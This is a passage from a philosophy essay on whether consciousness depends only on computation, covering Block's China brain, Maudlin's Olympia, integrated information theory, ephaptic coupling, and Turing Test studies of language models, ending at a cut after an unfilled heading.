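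Biologists can slow down part of a living brain, though. In 2008, Michael Long and Michale Fee cooled a region that controls singing in zebra finches. The birds' songs slowed by up to 45 per cent. Long and short elements stretched by about the same proportion, and the sounds themselves changed very little. This is the nearest thing so far to Suber's knob. But cooling also affects the chemistry of the cells, the rest of the brain keeps its usual speed, and the birds cannot tell us whether singing feels different.

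A talking subject would not solve this last problem, because both systems would give the same answers. Researchers might instead look in brain activity for a sign of consciousness that they had already tested on ordinary people. But if the sign was present in the fast system and absent in the slow one, that would not show that the experience had gone. Researchers would have linked the sign to consciousness by comparing people who were awake, asleep or under anaesthetic, and in those people timing and computation change together, so the sign might be tracking the speed of the process.

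## Does spatial arrangement matter to the mind?

A computation does not specify where its parts are or how long its steps take. Strict computationalism therefore implies that someone could spread a brain's neurons across the galaxy without changing its owner's experiences, as long as the neurons went on affecting one another in the same way. If a signal that used to take 20 milliseconds had to travel 100,000 light years, and everything else slowed down to match, a one-second thought would last about 5 million years.

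### A nation that imitates a brain

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Ned Block imagines an artificial body whose nerves communicate by radio with the roughly one billion people then living in China. Each citizen has a radio and is responsible for one entry in a table that describes how a particular person works. Satellites display a letter showing the system's current state. When the letter is G and signal 17 arrives, for example, one citizen presses a button that sends command 191 to the body and changes the letter to M. While the citizens keep this up, perhaps for an hour, the nation and the body together have the same functional organisation as that person.

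Block finds it absurd that this system would feel anything. He admits intuitions like this are fallible, but thinks we should reject a theory with an absurd consequence unless we have good independent reasons to believe it or can explain the absurdity away.

Some critics object that the nation would be too slow to hold a conversation. Block agrees with the strict computationalist that slowness does not rule out a mind. He says we might one day meet intelligent beings who look almost motionless to us except in time-lapse films, and he sees no reason to deny that they have minds.

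Putnam had tried to exclude such cases with a rule that nothing that can feel pain has parts that can also feel pain. Block replies with a story about tiny people who imitate ordinary matter by flying spaceships the size of our electrons and protons. If a traveller ate food made of this matter for several years, her body would come to consist mostly of spaceships, but her neurons would work as before. Block does not think she would feel any less. He suspects that we doubt that the nation has feelings partly because its inner workings are so unlike ours.

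Block's own nation is in a single state at a time, so it is more like the bell-ringing wheel with four positions than the counter with two wheels, and Chalmers can deny that it has a brain's causal topology. Philosophers often retell the story with each citizen playing the part of one neuron. He could not deny it of that version, though the nation would need about 86 billion people, some ten times as many as are alive.

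A computationalist can also answer that a lump of grey tissue seems no more likely to feel pain than a crowd does. Block responds that we know brains have experiences because we have them ourselves. That gives us a reason to ignore the intuition about brains, but it does not make the intuition about crowds reliable. Even a reliable intuition would be weak evidence about whether spatial arrangement matters, since the nation differs from a brain in its materials, its speed and the consciousness of its parts, as well as in the distances between those parts.

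### Taking a brain apart

In *The Story of a Brain* (1981), Arnold Zuboff describes a thought experiment that changes one thing at a time. Scientists keep a dying man's brain alive in a bath and stimulate it to give him pleasant experiences. Then a watchman falls against the bath and splits the brain in two.

1. The scientists plan to connect the halves with wires. This means giving up the condition that the halves must be close together.
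2. They realise that impulses would take longer to cross the gap than they used to, while impulses within each half would keep their normal speed. They therefore give each half a device that plays back the impulses it would have received from the other. The halves no longer affect each other.
3. They see no reason to run both halves on the same day.
4. Over the next thousand years, they divide the brain further, until each neuron has its own bath and its own operator.
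5. One operator realises that if distance, connection and timing are all irrelevant, a single neuron of each type could fire once and supply every experience anyone could have. Another notices that the necessary firings are already going on in the operators' own heads.

By the end, the operators have no reason to trust their experiences, including those that taught them about neurons, so an earlier step must be wrong.

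At every step the scientists ask how the change could make a difference to the neurons. A neuron responds the same way to the same impulse, whether the impulse comes from its neighbour, a wire or a recording, so each change looks harmless.

Maudlin (1989) points out in *Computation and Consciousness* that a computationalist can reject the second step. Suppose neuron A normally causes neuron B to fire. Once B is responding to a recording, it would fire even if A did not, so the two halves no longer implement the original computation.

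| What the scientists give up | Is it still the same computation? |
|---|---|
| Closeness | Yes, if the delays do not alter what happens next |
| Causal connection between the halves | No |
| Running both halves on the same day | No, if the halves are already disconnected |
| Separate neurons for separate firings | No |

This answer avoids the absurd conclusion, but it makes the man's experiences depend on what B *would have* done if A had fired differently. Suppose the scientists add a switch to each recording that would replace it with a live signal if the other half ever fired differently than expected. The other half always fires as expected, so the switch never moves, but B again depends on A in the required sense. It is hard to believe that an unused switch could restore the man's experiences.

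### Olympia

Maudlin designs a machine around this difficulty to find out how little a machine can do while still running a program that, according to computationalists, produces an experience such as a toothache.

He begins with Klara, an ordinary Turing machine made of clockwork, whose tape is a row of water troughs. A full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. Olympia is a second machine, built to repeat one particular run of Klara's program:

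1. An engineer rearranges the troughs into the order in which Klara visited them. If Klara visited a trough twice, the engineer adds another trough at the later position and joins the two with a pipe.
2. A mechanical arm moves along the row, filling or emptying each trough as Klara did. It ignores what the troughs contain.
3. The engineer puts a float in each trough and chains it to a spare copy of Klara. A wooden block holds each copy still, in the state that Klara had reached at that point.
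4. If a trough does not contain what it contained in the original run, its float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and the spare copy takes over from the arm.

Take a very simple program that empties every full trough and fills every empty one, and suppose that the original tape was full, empty, full:

| Tape at the start | Klara's result | The arm alone | Olympia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, empty, full | Empty, full, empty | Empty, full, empty | Empty, full, empty |
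| Full, full, full | Empty, empty, empty | Empty, full, empty | Empty, empty, empty |

The arm alone gives the wrong result on the second tape, so it is not running the program. Olympia processes both tapes correctly because the second float releases a spare copy. But on the original tape no float moves and the spare copies do nothing, so everything that happens in Olympia also happens when the arm works alone.

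Now suppose someone hangs a piece of metal between the gears of each spare copy, without touching them. If a block came out, the gears would jam. Olympia would therefore no longer do the right thing with other tapes, and has stopped running the program. Write *o* for Olympia before this change, *o*′ for Olympia after it, and Act for what physically happens during the run on the original tape:

$$\mathrm{Act}(o)=\mathrm{Act}(o') \qquad \mathrm{Impl}(o,C) \qquad \neg\,\mathrm{Impl}(o',C)$$

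Maudlin argues that three claims cannot all be true:

- Running the program is enough for a toothache.
- Nothing has a toothache unless it is performing some nontrivial computation.
- Whether a system has a toothache at a given time depends only on its physical activity at that time.

The first claim implies that *o* has a toothache. The second implies that *o*′ has none, because the arm only repeats a fixed routine. The third implies that either both have one or neither does. Maudlin rejects the first claim and concludes that running a program cannot be enough for experience.

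The third claim is attractive because experiences happen at particular times, and stimulating part of the brain can produce one at that moment. Maudlin compares the idle machinery to pins on a pinball table that the ball never touches. Removing them doesn't change the ball's path, only the path it would have taken if launched differently. He also imagines two recordings of someone's brain that show every neuron firing in the same way. Researchers would surely infer that the person had the same experience both times. But if a connection that played no part in either episode had broken between the recordings, a computationalist would have to allow that the person was conscious during the first and not the second.

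*o* and *o*′ run different computations, unlike the pair of systems that would refute strict computationalism directly. But the difference between them seems too slight to affect anyone's experience. It is also spatial, because moving the pieces of metal a few centimetres to one side would make Olympia run the program again.

### Does Olympia really compute?

One reply is that Olympia was never running the program. Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, argues that the input to a computation must be an active cause of what the machine does. The water in Olympia's troughs does not cause the arm to do anything, so a computationalist can deny that Olympia has a toothache.

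This deals with Olympia but not with the general problem. Klara responds to the tape, but a particular run may leave some of Klara's gears unused. If one of those gears rusted, Klara would go wrong on other tapes, but nothing in this run would change. Chalmers's counter with the rusty bell raised the same question.

Klein (2008) offers an answer in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, arguing that the activity of computing depends only on changes in the material that does the computing, and that a system can implement a program for some inputs and not others. On this view, the rusty gear limits what Klara could compute but does not affect what Klara is computing now, so consciousness can depend on a computation without depending on idle parts.

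Klein also has to explain why Olympia's arm alone does not run the program on the one tape that suits it. His later *Olympia and Other O-Machines* suggests an explanation. He treats machines that replay a fixed series of changes as similar to Turing's O-machines, which can get some answers in a single step from an "oracle" instead of working them out. We can tell which kind a machine is by intervening on its basic operations. According to Klein, Olympia does compute, but its architecture differs from an ordinary Turing machine's, so it does not threaten arguments about Turing machines. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, likewise thinks that Maudlin confuses an algorithm with the computing a machine actually does.

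These replies save computationalism by requiring that a computation have the right causes at work during the run, as well as a correct table of transitions. This requirement is reasonable, and it doesn't restrict distance or material, so a narrower form of implementation-independence still holds. Maudlin himself allows that a brain made of silicon or water pipes might be conscious, if its parts acted on one another as neurons do.

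Campero and colleagues include "slicing problems", a related puzzle about the number of minds, among the objections to digital consciousness. In 2022, Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy gave the example of a computer whose channels carry water. Someone slides a thin divider down the middle of every channel and gate, leaving two narrower computers side by side, each running the original program. If the first computer had a mind, there now seem to be two, though no water has been added and it all flows as before. A computationalist can say that there are two because one half could now change without the other. But then the number of minds depends on what the halves could do, even if they never behave differently from each other, and Maudlin found that kind of consequence incredible.

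### Integrated information theory

Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, reject computationalism for another reason. They hold that consciousness depends on a system's physical power to affect itself. They assess a group of units, such as neurons or logic gates, by how much its present state determines about its own past and future. They then look for the division of the group that would change this least. If even that division would change it, the group is integrated to some degree. A group more integrated than any other group it overlaps with is called a complex. According to IIT, each complex is conscious, to a degree measured by the quantity Φ.

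Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied this to two systems. The first has four simple units, P, Q, R and S, which switch on and off according to fixed rules. The second is a small computer that simulates the first. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, describe how the computer works. Four registers hold the current states of P, Q, R and S, other units store the rules, and a selecting circuit uses both to find the next states. A clock then lets the registers change.

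| | The original system | The computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates for each step of the original | 1 | 8 |
| Complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | High for a system of this size | 6 or less in each complex |

The computer as a whole is not integrated at all, because its signals pass through bottlenecks. When Marshall and colleagues gave both systems a different set of rules, the cause-and-effect structure of the four units changed a great deal, while the computer's remained much the same. A larger computer of this design could simulate a much more complicated system, perhaps even a brain, and would still divide into small complexes.

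The computer's four registers go through the same states as the original units, and would do so from any starting point. The two systems therefore seem to meet Chalmers's conditions for implementing the same combinatorial-state automaton. If IIT is true, this is the kind of pair that would make strict computationalism false.

A defender could say that C should include the direct physical connections between the units. The computer would then not implement C, because P affects Q directly in the original system, but in the computer it does so only through the stored rules. This would be another wide account of computation, one that specifies wiring instead of durations. It would also meet Kanai and Ma's challenge to identify a structure that the simulation lacks. Supporters of IIT have identified such a structure, though they still have to show that it matters.

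In *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, Tononi and Christof Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space-time around the computer. The comparison makes the same point as Harnad's furnace and is open to the same reply. But unlike Harnad, supporters of IIT say which physical property the simulation is missing. The property is not biological. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain whose causal structure closely resembled a natural brain's would be conscious as we are. Distance itself does not matter either, since moving the four units further apart would not change Φ, provided they still affected one another directly and in the same way.

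IIT also conflicts with Maudlin's claim that only present activity matters. Marshall and colleagues predict that neurons that are silent but could fire contribute to experience, while neurons that something has prevented from firing do not. If experiments confirmed this, idle machinery would matter, and computationalists would have a good answer to Olympia. But if preventing silent neurons from firing changed no other neuron's activity, the person's reports would also stay the same.

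### What the tests of the theory show

IIT has some support from experiments on people. Its proponents predicted that consciousness needs a brain whose activity is both varied and well coordinated. Researchers now test for such activity by sending a magnetic pulse into the brain and measuring how complex the electrical response is. This measure distinguishes well between conscious people and those in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that supporters of newer theories say those theories can also explain this result.

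In April 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a large test of IIT against global workspace theory in *Nature*. Global workspace theorists hold that information becomes conscious when a network that includes the front of the brain makes it available to many other systems. Supporters of both theories helped design the test and agreed on its predictions beforehand. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Researchers measured blood flow in the brains of 120 participants, magnetic signals from the brains of 102, and electrical signals from electrodes inside the brains of 34 people with epilepsy.

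Neither theory passed every test. As supporters of IIT had predicted, some areas at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the image was visible. But the back of the brain did not show the lasting synchrony that the theory also requires. Global workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when the image appeared and another when it disappeared. The researchers found little sign of the second burst, and the front of the brain carried only some of the information about what people saw.

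Even a clear victory for IIT would not have refuted computationalism. The experiment compared where and when different parts of ordinary brains were active. If it had shown that experience arises in the back of the brain, a computationalist could say that the right computation takes place there. To decide the issue, researchers would have to compare two systems that ran the same computation but had different wiring, and none of the participants made that possible.

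They would also need a way to tell which system was conscious. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes three circuits that could each open a tollbooth gate after counting eight coins. The circuits behave identically and even go through the same sequence of overall states, but have different cause-and-effect structures. Similarly, an engineer can replace a network that contains loops with one that gives the same outputs but passes signals only forwards. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) notes that the forward-only network has a Φ of zero. Because their outputs are the same, both networks would say they were conscious if they could talk.

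In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued from such cases that experiments based on people's reports cannot support the claim that consciousness requires loops. Marshall and colleagues reply that we can extend a theory to machines once it has done well enough in healthy adults. This is sensible in general, but it helps here only if the evidence from people also favours IIT over a computational theory that predicts the same results in people.

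### Electric fields between neurons

Neurons mostly communicate through synapses, the junctions where one cell passes a signal to another. But an active neuron also produces a weak electric field, which can affect its neighbours without any synapse. Physiologists call this ephaptic coupling. In 1940, Bernhard Katz and Otto Schmitt found that an impulse in one crab nerve fibre changed how easily an adjacent fibre would fire.

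The effect of an electric field on a single neuron is usually small. A field of 1 volt per metre shifts the voltage across the neuron's membrane by about 0.1 to 0.2 millivolts, whereas a resting neuron often needs a change of about 15 millivolts to fire. A neuron already close to firing is easier to influence. In 2011, Costas Anastassiou and colleagues applied weak, slowly changing fields to slices of rat cortex. The fields changed the membrane voltage by less than half a millivolt, but this was enough to affect when the neurons fired.

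The position of neurons matters in the fruit fly's sense of smell. The fly's smell neurons sit in small groups, with each group inside a tiny hair. Chih-Ying Su and colleagues reported in 2012 that when one neuron in a hair becomes active, it can inhibit its neighbour even though no synapse connects them. This effect can change the fly's behaviour. Neurons in different hairs would not affect each other in this way.

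In 2019, Chia-Chu Chiang and colleagues in Dominique Durand's laboratory studied slow waves of activity in slices of mouse hippocampus, which resembled some of the waves in deep sleep. The waves travelled at about 0.1 metres a second and continued when drugs blocked the synapses. The researchers then cut a slice completely in two. The waves crossed the cut when the pieces were very close together, but stopped when they were 0.4 millimetres apart. Applying an external electric field could also weaken or block a wave, which suggests that the tissue's own field was carrying it across.

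So it can matter where neurons are, and a diagram of only their synapses leaves out some of the ways they affect one another. These experiments do not show that experience depends on electric fields, since a slice of hippocampus in a dish presumably has no experiences, and people woken from deep sleep often report none.

### The field as one more variable

A program can include the field. If we treat neurons as points in uniform tissue, the voltage that the others produce around neuron *i* is roughly

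$$V_i=\frac{1}{4\pi\sigma}\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{I_j}{r_{ij}}$$

Here *I*ⱼ is the current that flows out of neuron *j* into the tissue, *r*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the two neurons, and σ measures how well the tissue conducts. The next state of neuron *i* depends on the signals it receives through its synapses and on *V*ᵢ. But since *V*ᵢ depends on what the other neurons are doing, we can write the whole rule in the form that Chalmers uses:

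$$x_i'=F_i(x_1,\ldots,x_n,V_i)=G_i(x_1,\ldots,x_n)$$

The second version of the rule no longer includes the field, and it keeps the distances only as numbers that determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Chiang and colleagues did something similar when they reproduced the travelling waves in a computer model. If the field matters only because it makes neurons more or less likely to fire, it is part of the causal topology, and a system without a field could implement the same computation by other means.

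Spatial arrangement would matter if the brain's electromagnetic field were itself conscious. Johnjoe McFadden and Susan Pockett have each defended a version of this theory. Part of its appeal is that a field is a single continuous thing, as experience seems to be, whereas neurons fire separately, in different places. A program could calculate the strength of the field at every point without producing the field. The computer would have electric fields of its own, but their shape would depend on its circuits, not on the brain it was simulating.

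Experiments from the 1950s count against a simple version of this view. Karl Lashley and Roger Sperry tested an earlier theory that perception depends on electric currents spreading through the cortex. Lashley and colleagues put gold foil and pins on or in the visual cortex of animals to short-circuit the currents. Sperry and colleagues inserted metal wires or insulating plates of mica into the visual cortex of cats. The animals could still tell patterns apart, which would be surprising if the large-scale shape of the field determined what they saw. But the field may have re-formed around the obstacles, as the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler objected. The researchers also could measure only the animals' behavior.

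The apparent unity of experience is also weak evidence for a conscious field. Electromagnetic fields extend well beyond the skull and overlap with those of other people and machines, so a field theorist must explain why one person's experience ends where it does. A system also doesn't have to be continuous to represent the world as a unified scene.

### A spatial difference that would refute computationalism

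A change of layout would refute strict computationalism only if it altered experience while every part continued to affect the others as before. Suppose that surgeons could move two groups of a person's neurons a centimetre further apart, lengthening the fibres between them without adding any delay, and use tiny electrodes to replace the influence that each neuron used to receive from the field. Every neuron would then fire exactly when it would have fired before, and would also have responded in the same way to any other input. But the field in the space between the groups would have changed. If the person's experience changed too, computationalism would be false. It would also be false if Findlay and colleagues' four units had an experience that the computer simulating them lacked.

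No finding so far refutes strict computationalism in this way. The scattered nation, the divided brain and Olympia are thought experiments, and IIT's conclusion about the computer follows only if we accept the theory. In the experiments on electric fields, the field had a measurable effect by changing whether or when neurons fired. As with the timing of smells in mice, this shows only that a model without the field can be incomplete.

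## What passing a behavioural test would show

Two systems that run the same computation give the same answers, so no conversation could reveal that a difference in timing or wiring had given only one of them a mind. Yet behaviour is the main evidence we have about other minds, and under Harnad's third tenet it is the best a computationalist can hope for. How much passing a behavioural test would show depends on the kind of machine that passes it.

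Suppose three machines attempt T2, the test of written conversation, and T3, the test of everything people do, including bodily action. The first is a computer that only receives and sends text, and its abilities depend entirely on its program. The second is a hybrid, such as a robot whose program works with sensors, motors and perhaps some analog machinery. The third does no computing, and might consist of coupled moving parts like those of Watt's governor.

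| Candidate | Test | If it passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely computational | T2 | Computation is enough for conversation, but the Chinese Room argument applies | Another program might pass |
| Purely computational | T3 | Impossible without a body | Certain, so no evidence about minds |
| Hybrid | T2 | Little follows, since the program alone might have been enough | Another design might pass |
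| Hybrid | T3 | Both sides expect this, since acting takes sensors and motors | Another design might pass |
| Non-computational | T2 or T3 | The behaviour does not require computation. If the machine also has a mind, computationalism is false | Another design might pass |

A single failure shows very little. Computationalists would have to worry only if someone found a general reason why no program could pass.

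The third machine seems to offer the most direct refutation, because any mental states it had could not be computational. But a computationalist could deny that it had mental states. Or, like Chalmers, she could describe its parts and their interactions as a combinatorial-state automaton, and conclude that it was computing.

Harnad adds that a candidate found in nature, which nobody built or understood, would not test any theory of the mind. People pass T3 every day, but this does not show which theory is right.

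### The one pass that the Chinese Room threatens

Searle thought his Chinese Room refuted the Turing Test in general. Harnad thinks it threatens only a purely computational candidate that passes T2, because Searle can take a candidate's place only if it is nothing more than a program. T2 restricts a candidate's inputs and outputs but not what happens in between, so a candidate that passed might also contain analog devices or light sensors.

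Harnad combines this with two other claims he accepts. One is his grounding hypothesis, that only a system able to pass T3 could pass T2. The other is a conjecture he attributes to Turing, that a system that passes has a mind. But if the grounding hypothesis turned out to be false and a bare program passed T2, he would make an exception to the conjecture and say that the program had no mind.

Harnad has several reasons for the grounding hypothesis. A pen-pal might enclose a photograph or a blue object and ask for comments. Harnad points out that many species can act in the world without having language, but he knows of none that have language without being able to act. In *Minds, Brains and Turing*, Harnad (2012) says the idea that symbol manipulation alone could pass T2 is probably a fiction.

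The example of the photograph is less convincing now, because many current programs can describe a picture they receive as a list of numbers, and Searle could do the arithmetic on those numbers without seeing the picture. The blue object is still a problem for a program without a camera, but few tests of conversation include physical objects.

Harnad admits that his exception would be hard to follow in practice. If we discovered that a lifelong pen-pal was just a computer, many of us would refuse to switch it off. We might say that this particular computer had a mind even though its program alone did not, but that claim would abandon implementation-independence. Harnad suspects that we would still hesitate to switch it off even if someone had been moving the program to a different computer every day.

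### Speed and layout behind the screen

Suppose that a program needs 10¹² steps to answer a question. A computer that takes 10¹² steps a second will answer in one second, but a computer that takes 10⁹ steps a second will need about 17 minutes. Both go through the same states and produce the same words. If a program needs *N* steps, a machine takes *f* steps a second, and judges will wait at most *d* seconds, the machine can pass only if

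$$\frac{N}{f}\le d$$

A time limit makes speed part of the test, even though speed is not part of the computation. In a five-minute test, a very slow computer could not answer even one question. A fast computer might do one at a time what a brain does all at once, and the judge would be unable to tell.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, tested language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing. To imitate a person typing, they had to delay each message by one second, plus about 0.3 seconds for every character in it and 0.03 seconds for every character in the previous message. They also added a random pause to imitate thinking. Without that pause, a 30-character reply to a 40-character message took about 11 seconds. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, showed judges the human's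 answer and the model's answer at the same time, so the judges could not tell which had taken longer.

The judge cannot tell from the text how the hardware is laid out in space. The same reply could come from one chip or from thousands of chips in different buildings, as long as it arrives in time.

In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) argues that written questions can reveal physical differences between candidates. His questions draw on the associations that people build up over a lifetime, and he thinks they would expose any computer that had not experienced the world as we have. Dyer's question about reaching round behind one's neck is similar, since the answer depends on arm length. But such questions reveal a physical difference only if it changes the answers. If surgeons moved a person's neurons further apart and every neuron went on firing as before, she would give the same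 answers to all of French's questions.

A hybrid might therefore be needed to have a mind but not to pass a behavioural test, or the other way round. If minds depend on direct physical connections, as supporters of integrated information theory believe, an ordinary computer could pass T2 without having a mind. Conversely, a robot would need a hand to pass a test that involves picking up a cup, even if its mind is nothing but computation.

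### Block's lookup table

Behaviour also fails to show which computation is going on inside. In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that could pass T2 without doing anything we would call thinking. Its programmers prepare it like this:

1. They fix the length of the test and the fastest speed at which a judge can type, so that the number of possible conversations is finite.
2. They list every message with which a judge could begin, and write a sensible reply to each.
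3. For each of these exchanges, they list everything the judge could type next and write a reply to that, and so on until the time runs out.

During the test, the machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the reply that the programmers wrote. All the intelligence in its answers is theirs, and Block thought the machine itself had no more intelligence than a toaster.

Nobody could build it. Jones and Bergen limited messages to 300 characters. If a keyboard has 50 characters and the judge sends four messages of that length, the table needs

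$$50^{4\times 300}=50^{1200}\approx 10^{2039}$$

entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block needed only the possibility in principle, because he was attacking the idea that intelligence consists in being disposed to give sensible answers. In practice, the size of the table gives us a reason to take a pass more seriously. Any real machine that passes must have some more economical way of producing its answers, though we cannot tell from the answers what it is.

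A mindless machine that passed T2 would not refute computationalism, because computationalists could say that it was running the wrong program. But this means that passing T2 cannot show that a machine is running the right program, so computationalists would have to examine its internal workings to find out. Harnad's demand for a lifetime of testing does not remove this difficulty, because a lifetime is finite and an enormously larger table could still cover it.

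### A computational core with sensors and motors

Harnad asks whether a robot could pass T3 if it had sensors and moving parts on the outside and a computer on the inside doing everything else. He says computationalism fails if no such robot could pass. The reasoning is that if our mental states were just computational states, a computer could go through the same states, and with suitable sensors and motors it should be able to do what we do.

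A robot's failure would not by itself refute computationalism, because its computer might go through the right states too slowly. In *A Turing Robot Is Not a Turing Machine (Reply to Bernard Baars)*, Harnad notes that a serial computer simulates parallel processes in virtual time, not real time. A robot has to catch a ball in real time. Elsewhere he suggests that serial processors might be unable to pass T3. If slowness were the only obstacle, a strict computationalist could say that the robot, like Dennett's slow twin, has a mind but cannot keep up with the world. A robot could also fail because of clumsy hands or poor artificial skin rather than its computer core. Failure would count against computationalism only if every such core failed even with excellent sensors and as much speed as it needed.

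Engineers must also decide before the test where the sensors end. A human eye has more than 100 million light-sensitive cells but only about a million nerve fibres leading to the brain, so a good deal of processing happens before any signal leaves the eye. If engineers could set this boundary after the test, they could count every awkward non-computational process as part of a sensor, and the core would be computational by definition.

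Harnad cannot say whether the division is possible, but he doubts it. He thinks sensing and moving are mostly what the brain does "through and through", and that the brain, like the heart, has no separate computational core. He expects a successful robot to contain internal processes that preserve the spatial shape of what it senses, like the maps in the brain's visual areas, where neighbouring regions respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. If he is right, layout would matter to passing T3. But a program can also record which points are next to which, so the existence of such maps would not be enough to show that a computer could not replace them.

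Harnad says that even if a robot with a computational core passed T3, computationalism would not be proved, because T3 leaves out what it feels like to think. The robot would show that computation, with sensors and motors attached, can explain everything people do, which would strongly support the weaker thesis that computations explain behaviour. It would also show that Harnad was wrong to expect a more thoroughly hybrid machine.

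Harnad nevertheless thinks that T3 is as good a test as we will get. He imagines discovering that nine friends of 40 years are all artificial. Three work quite differently from us inside, three work as we do but are made of synthetic materials, and three are made of the same biological molecules as we are. He argues that none of them could safely lose their civil rights. This is a persuasive answer to a moral question, where a mistake would be terrible for the friend. But it gives no reason to think that all nine have minds *because* of their computations, which is what a computationalist would need.

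### Language models in the Turing Test

No machine has passed T2 as Harnad defines it, but language models have passed shorter tests. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from a website for paid research participants. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine for up to five minutes and then decided which was the person. A machine that nobody could tell from a human being would win half the time. Over 1,023 games, judges picked the machine this often:

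| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without a persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to write like a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang and mostly replies in fewer than five words. When GPT-4.5 used it, judges picked the model as the human more often than they picked the real people. The judges usually recognised ELIZA, so they were not simply guessing. When ELIZA fooled them, it was often because they did not expect a machine to be so rude or sarcastic.

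Most judges made small talk. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, and not knowing something was one of the better signs that a candidate was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems and does not directly test intelligence.

Segersven and Henttonen ran longer games in May 2026. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because it would have learned from much less Finnish than English, and because everyday spoken Finnish is very different from the formal written language. They asked the model to write its own instructions for passing as a person. In 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges identified the human, 16 took the machine for the human and three were undecided.

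Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. In the 23 rounds where they explicitly gave this reason, they were right twice and wrong 15 times. The researchers also helped the model by telling it to match the length of the human's answer. 36 games are too few to show that judges were only guessing, because the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about two in three.

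In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one of their participants mistook the model for a person. They conclude that it is premature to say language models have passed. Jones and Bergen attribute such results to older models. The experiments differed in both their rules and their models, so we cannot tell which explains the different results, but the later successes show at least that language models do not always fail.

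All of this is a long way from a lifetime. Someone who chatted with a pen-pal for an hour a week would complete the equivalent of about 25,000 five-minute games in 40 years. Suppose that a single slip would expose a machine, and that it has the same small chance *p* of slipping in each game. To have an even chance of surviving all 25,000, it would need

$$(1-p)^{25{,}000}\ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p\le \text{about } \frac{1}{36{,}000}$$

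No experiment with a thousand games could show that a machine was this reliable. Recent experiments do show that programs without bodies can hold short conversations as convincingly as people, so Harnad was too harsh when he wrote in 2001 that fooling 70 per cent of people once has no scientific meaning. But the experiments do not show that a program could keep this up for decades, with friends who remember what it told them.

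### Two readings of the same results

In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) holds that ChatGPT does not understand what it writes, and that we do not know how it writes so well. On his view, then, a language model that passed T2 would leave part of the scientific task undone, because engineers would have built it without being able to explain its success.

*A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs* includes an exchange with ChatGPT about a June 2026 essay by the writer Ted Chiang, in which Harnad agrees with Chiang that current AI is not conscious. He thinks people are easily misled because, for as long as our species has had language, nothing but humans has come close to talking like a human, so we never evolved any protection against cheats. Language models cheat, he says, because they have swallowed an enormous amount of writing by people whose words *were* connected to the world.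 He calls this the "Big Gulp", and suspects that the structure of language itself, at such a scale, explains much of their success.

Harnad says he is as confident that language models do not feel as he is that people do, and that this confidence comes from empathy. He continued the exchange with another language model, Claude, which replied that his empathy is the same faculty he thinks chatbots can mislead. Harnad wrote that he was tempted not to contest the point, but repeated that the models cheat. The objection is a good one, because if our sense of other minds is unreliable with chatbots, we can't rely on it to conclude that they don't feel.

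In a French piece on the Turing Test, Harnad rejects the claim that language models have passed it. He says the claim confuses being indistinguishable from a person in short written exchanges with having the full range of human abilities over a lifetime. He concedes that conversation is no longer a demanding enough test, because a machine can do well by absorbing a huge record of what people have said about what they can do.

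Harnad's grounding hypothesis would be false if a model that had learned only from text passed a lifelong T2. He would still deny that the model had a mind, because he made an exception for this case. No T2 result could therefore convince him that a language model understands, so his case against its understanding has to rest on the Chinese Room.

In a 2025 exchange he goes further and says that the symbol grounding problem has already refuted the idea that cognition is just computation. As with his argument from transducers, this conclusion follows only if cognition includes sensing and acting, and not just what happens between them.

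The evidence that language models lack something is mixed. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the facts and slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. French and Harnad would both have predicted this. But in the Finnish games, judges who looked for signs of a body and physical surroundings did no better than chance, although they tried this in only 14 rounds.

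A computationalist can see language models as evidence that computation does more than critics expected. The psychologist Gary Lupyan argued in a February 2026 talk, whose abstract appears on Harnad's site, that pattern matching is a key part of real intelligence, not a poor substitute for it. His main evidence is that language models can make sense of text in which nonsense has replaced most of the meaningful words. Given "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", a model can produce "He dragged a spare chair". This counts against the view that the models only repeat what they have read and supports the thesis that computations explain intelligent behaviour.

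The models' success with nonsense does not support the strong thesis, because it is just more behaviour. The strong thesis also does not imply that language models have minds. A computationalist can believe that the right program is enough for a mind and deny that any language model runs it, just as she can deny that Block's table does. But if she also accepts Harnad's third tenet, that there is no better test than the Turing Test, and some language model eventually passes that test for a lifetime, she will have no good reason left to deny that it has a mind.

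### What a robot would need to pass T3

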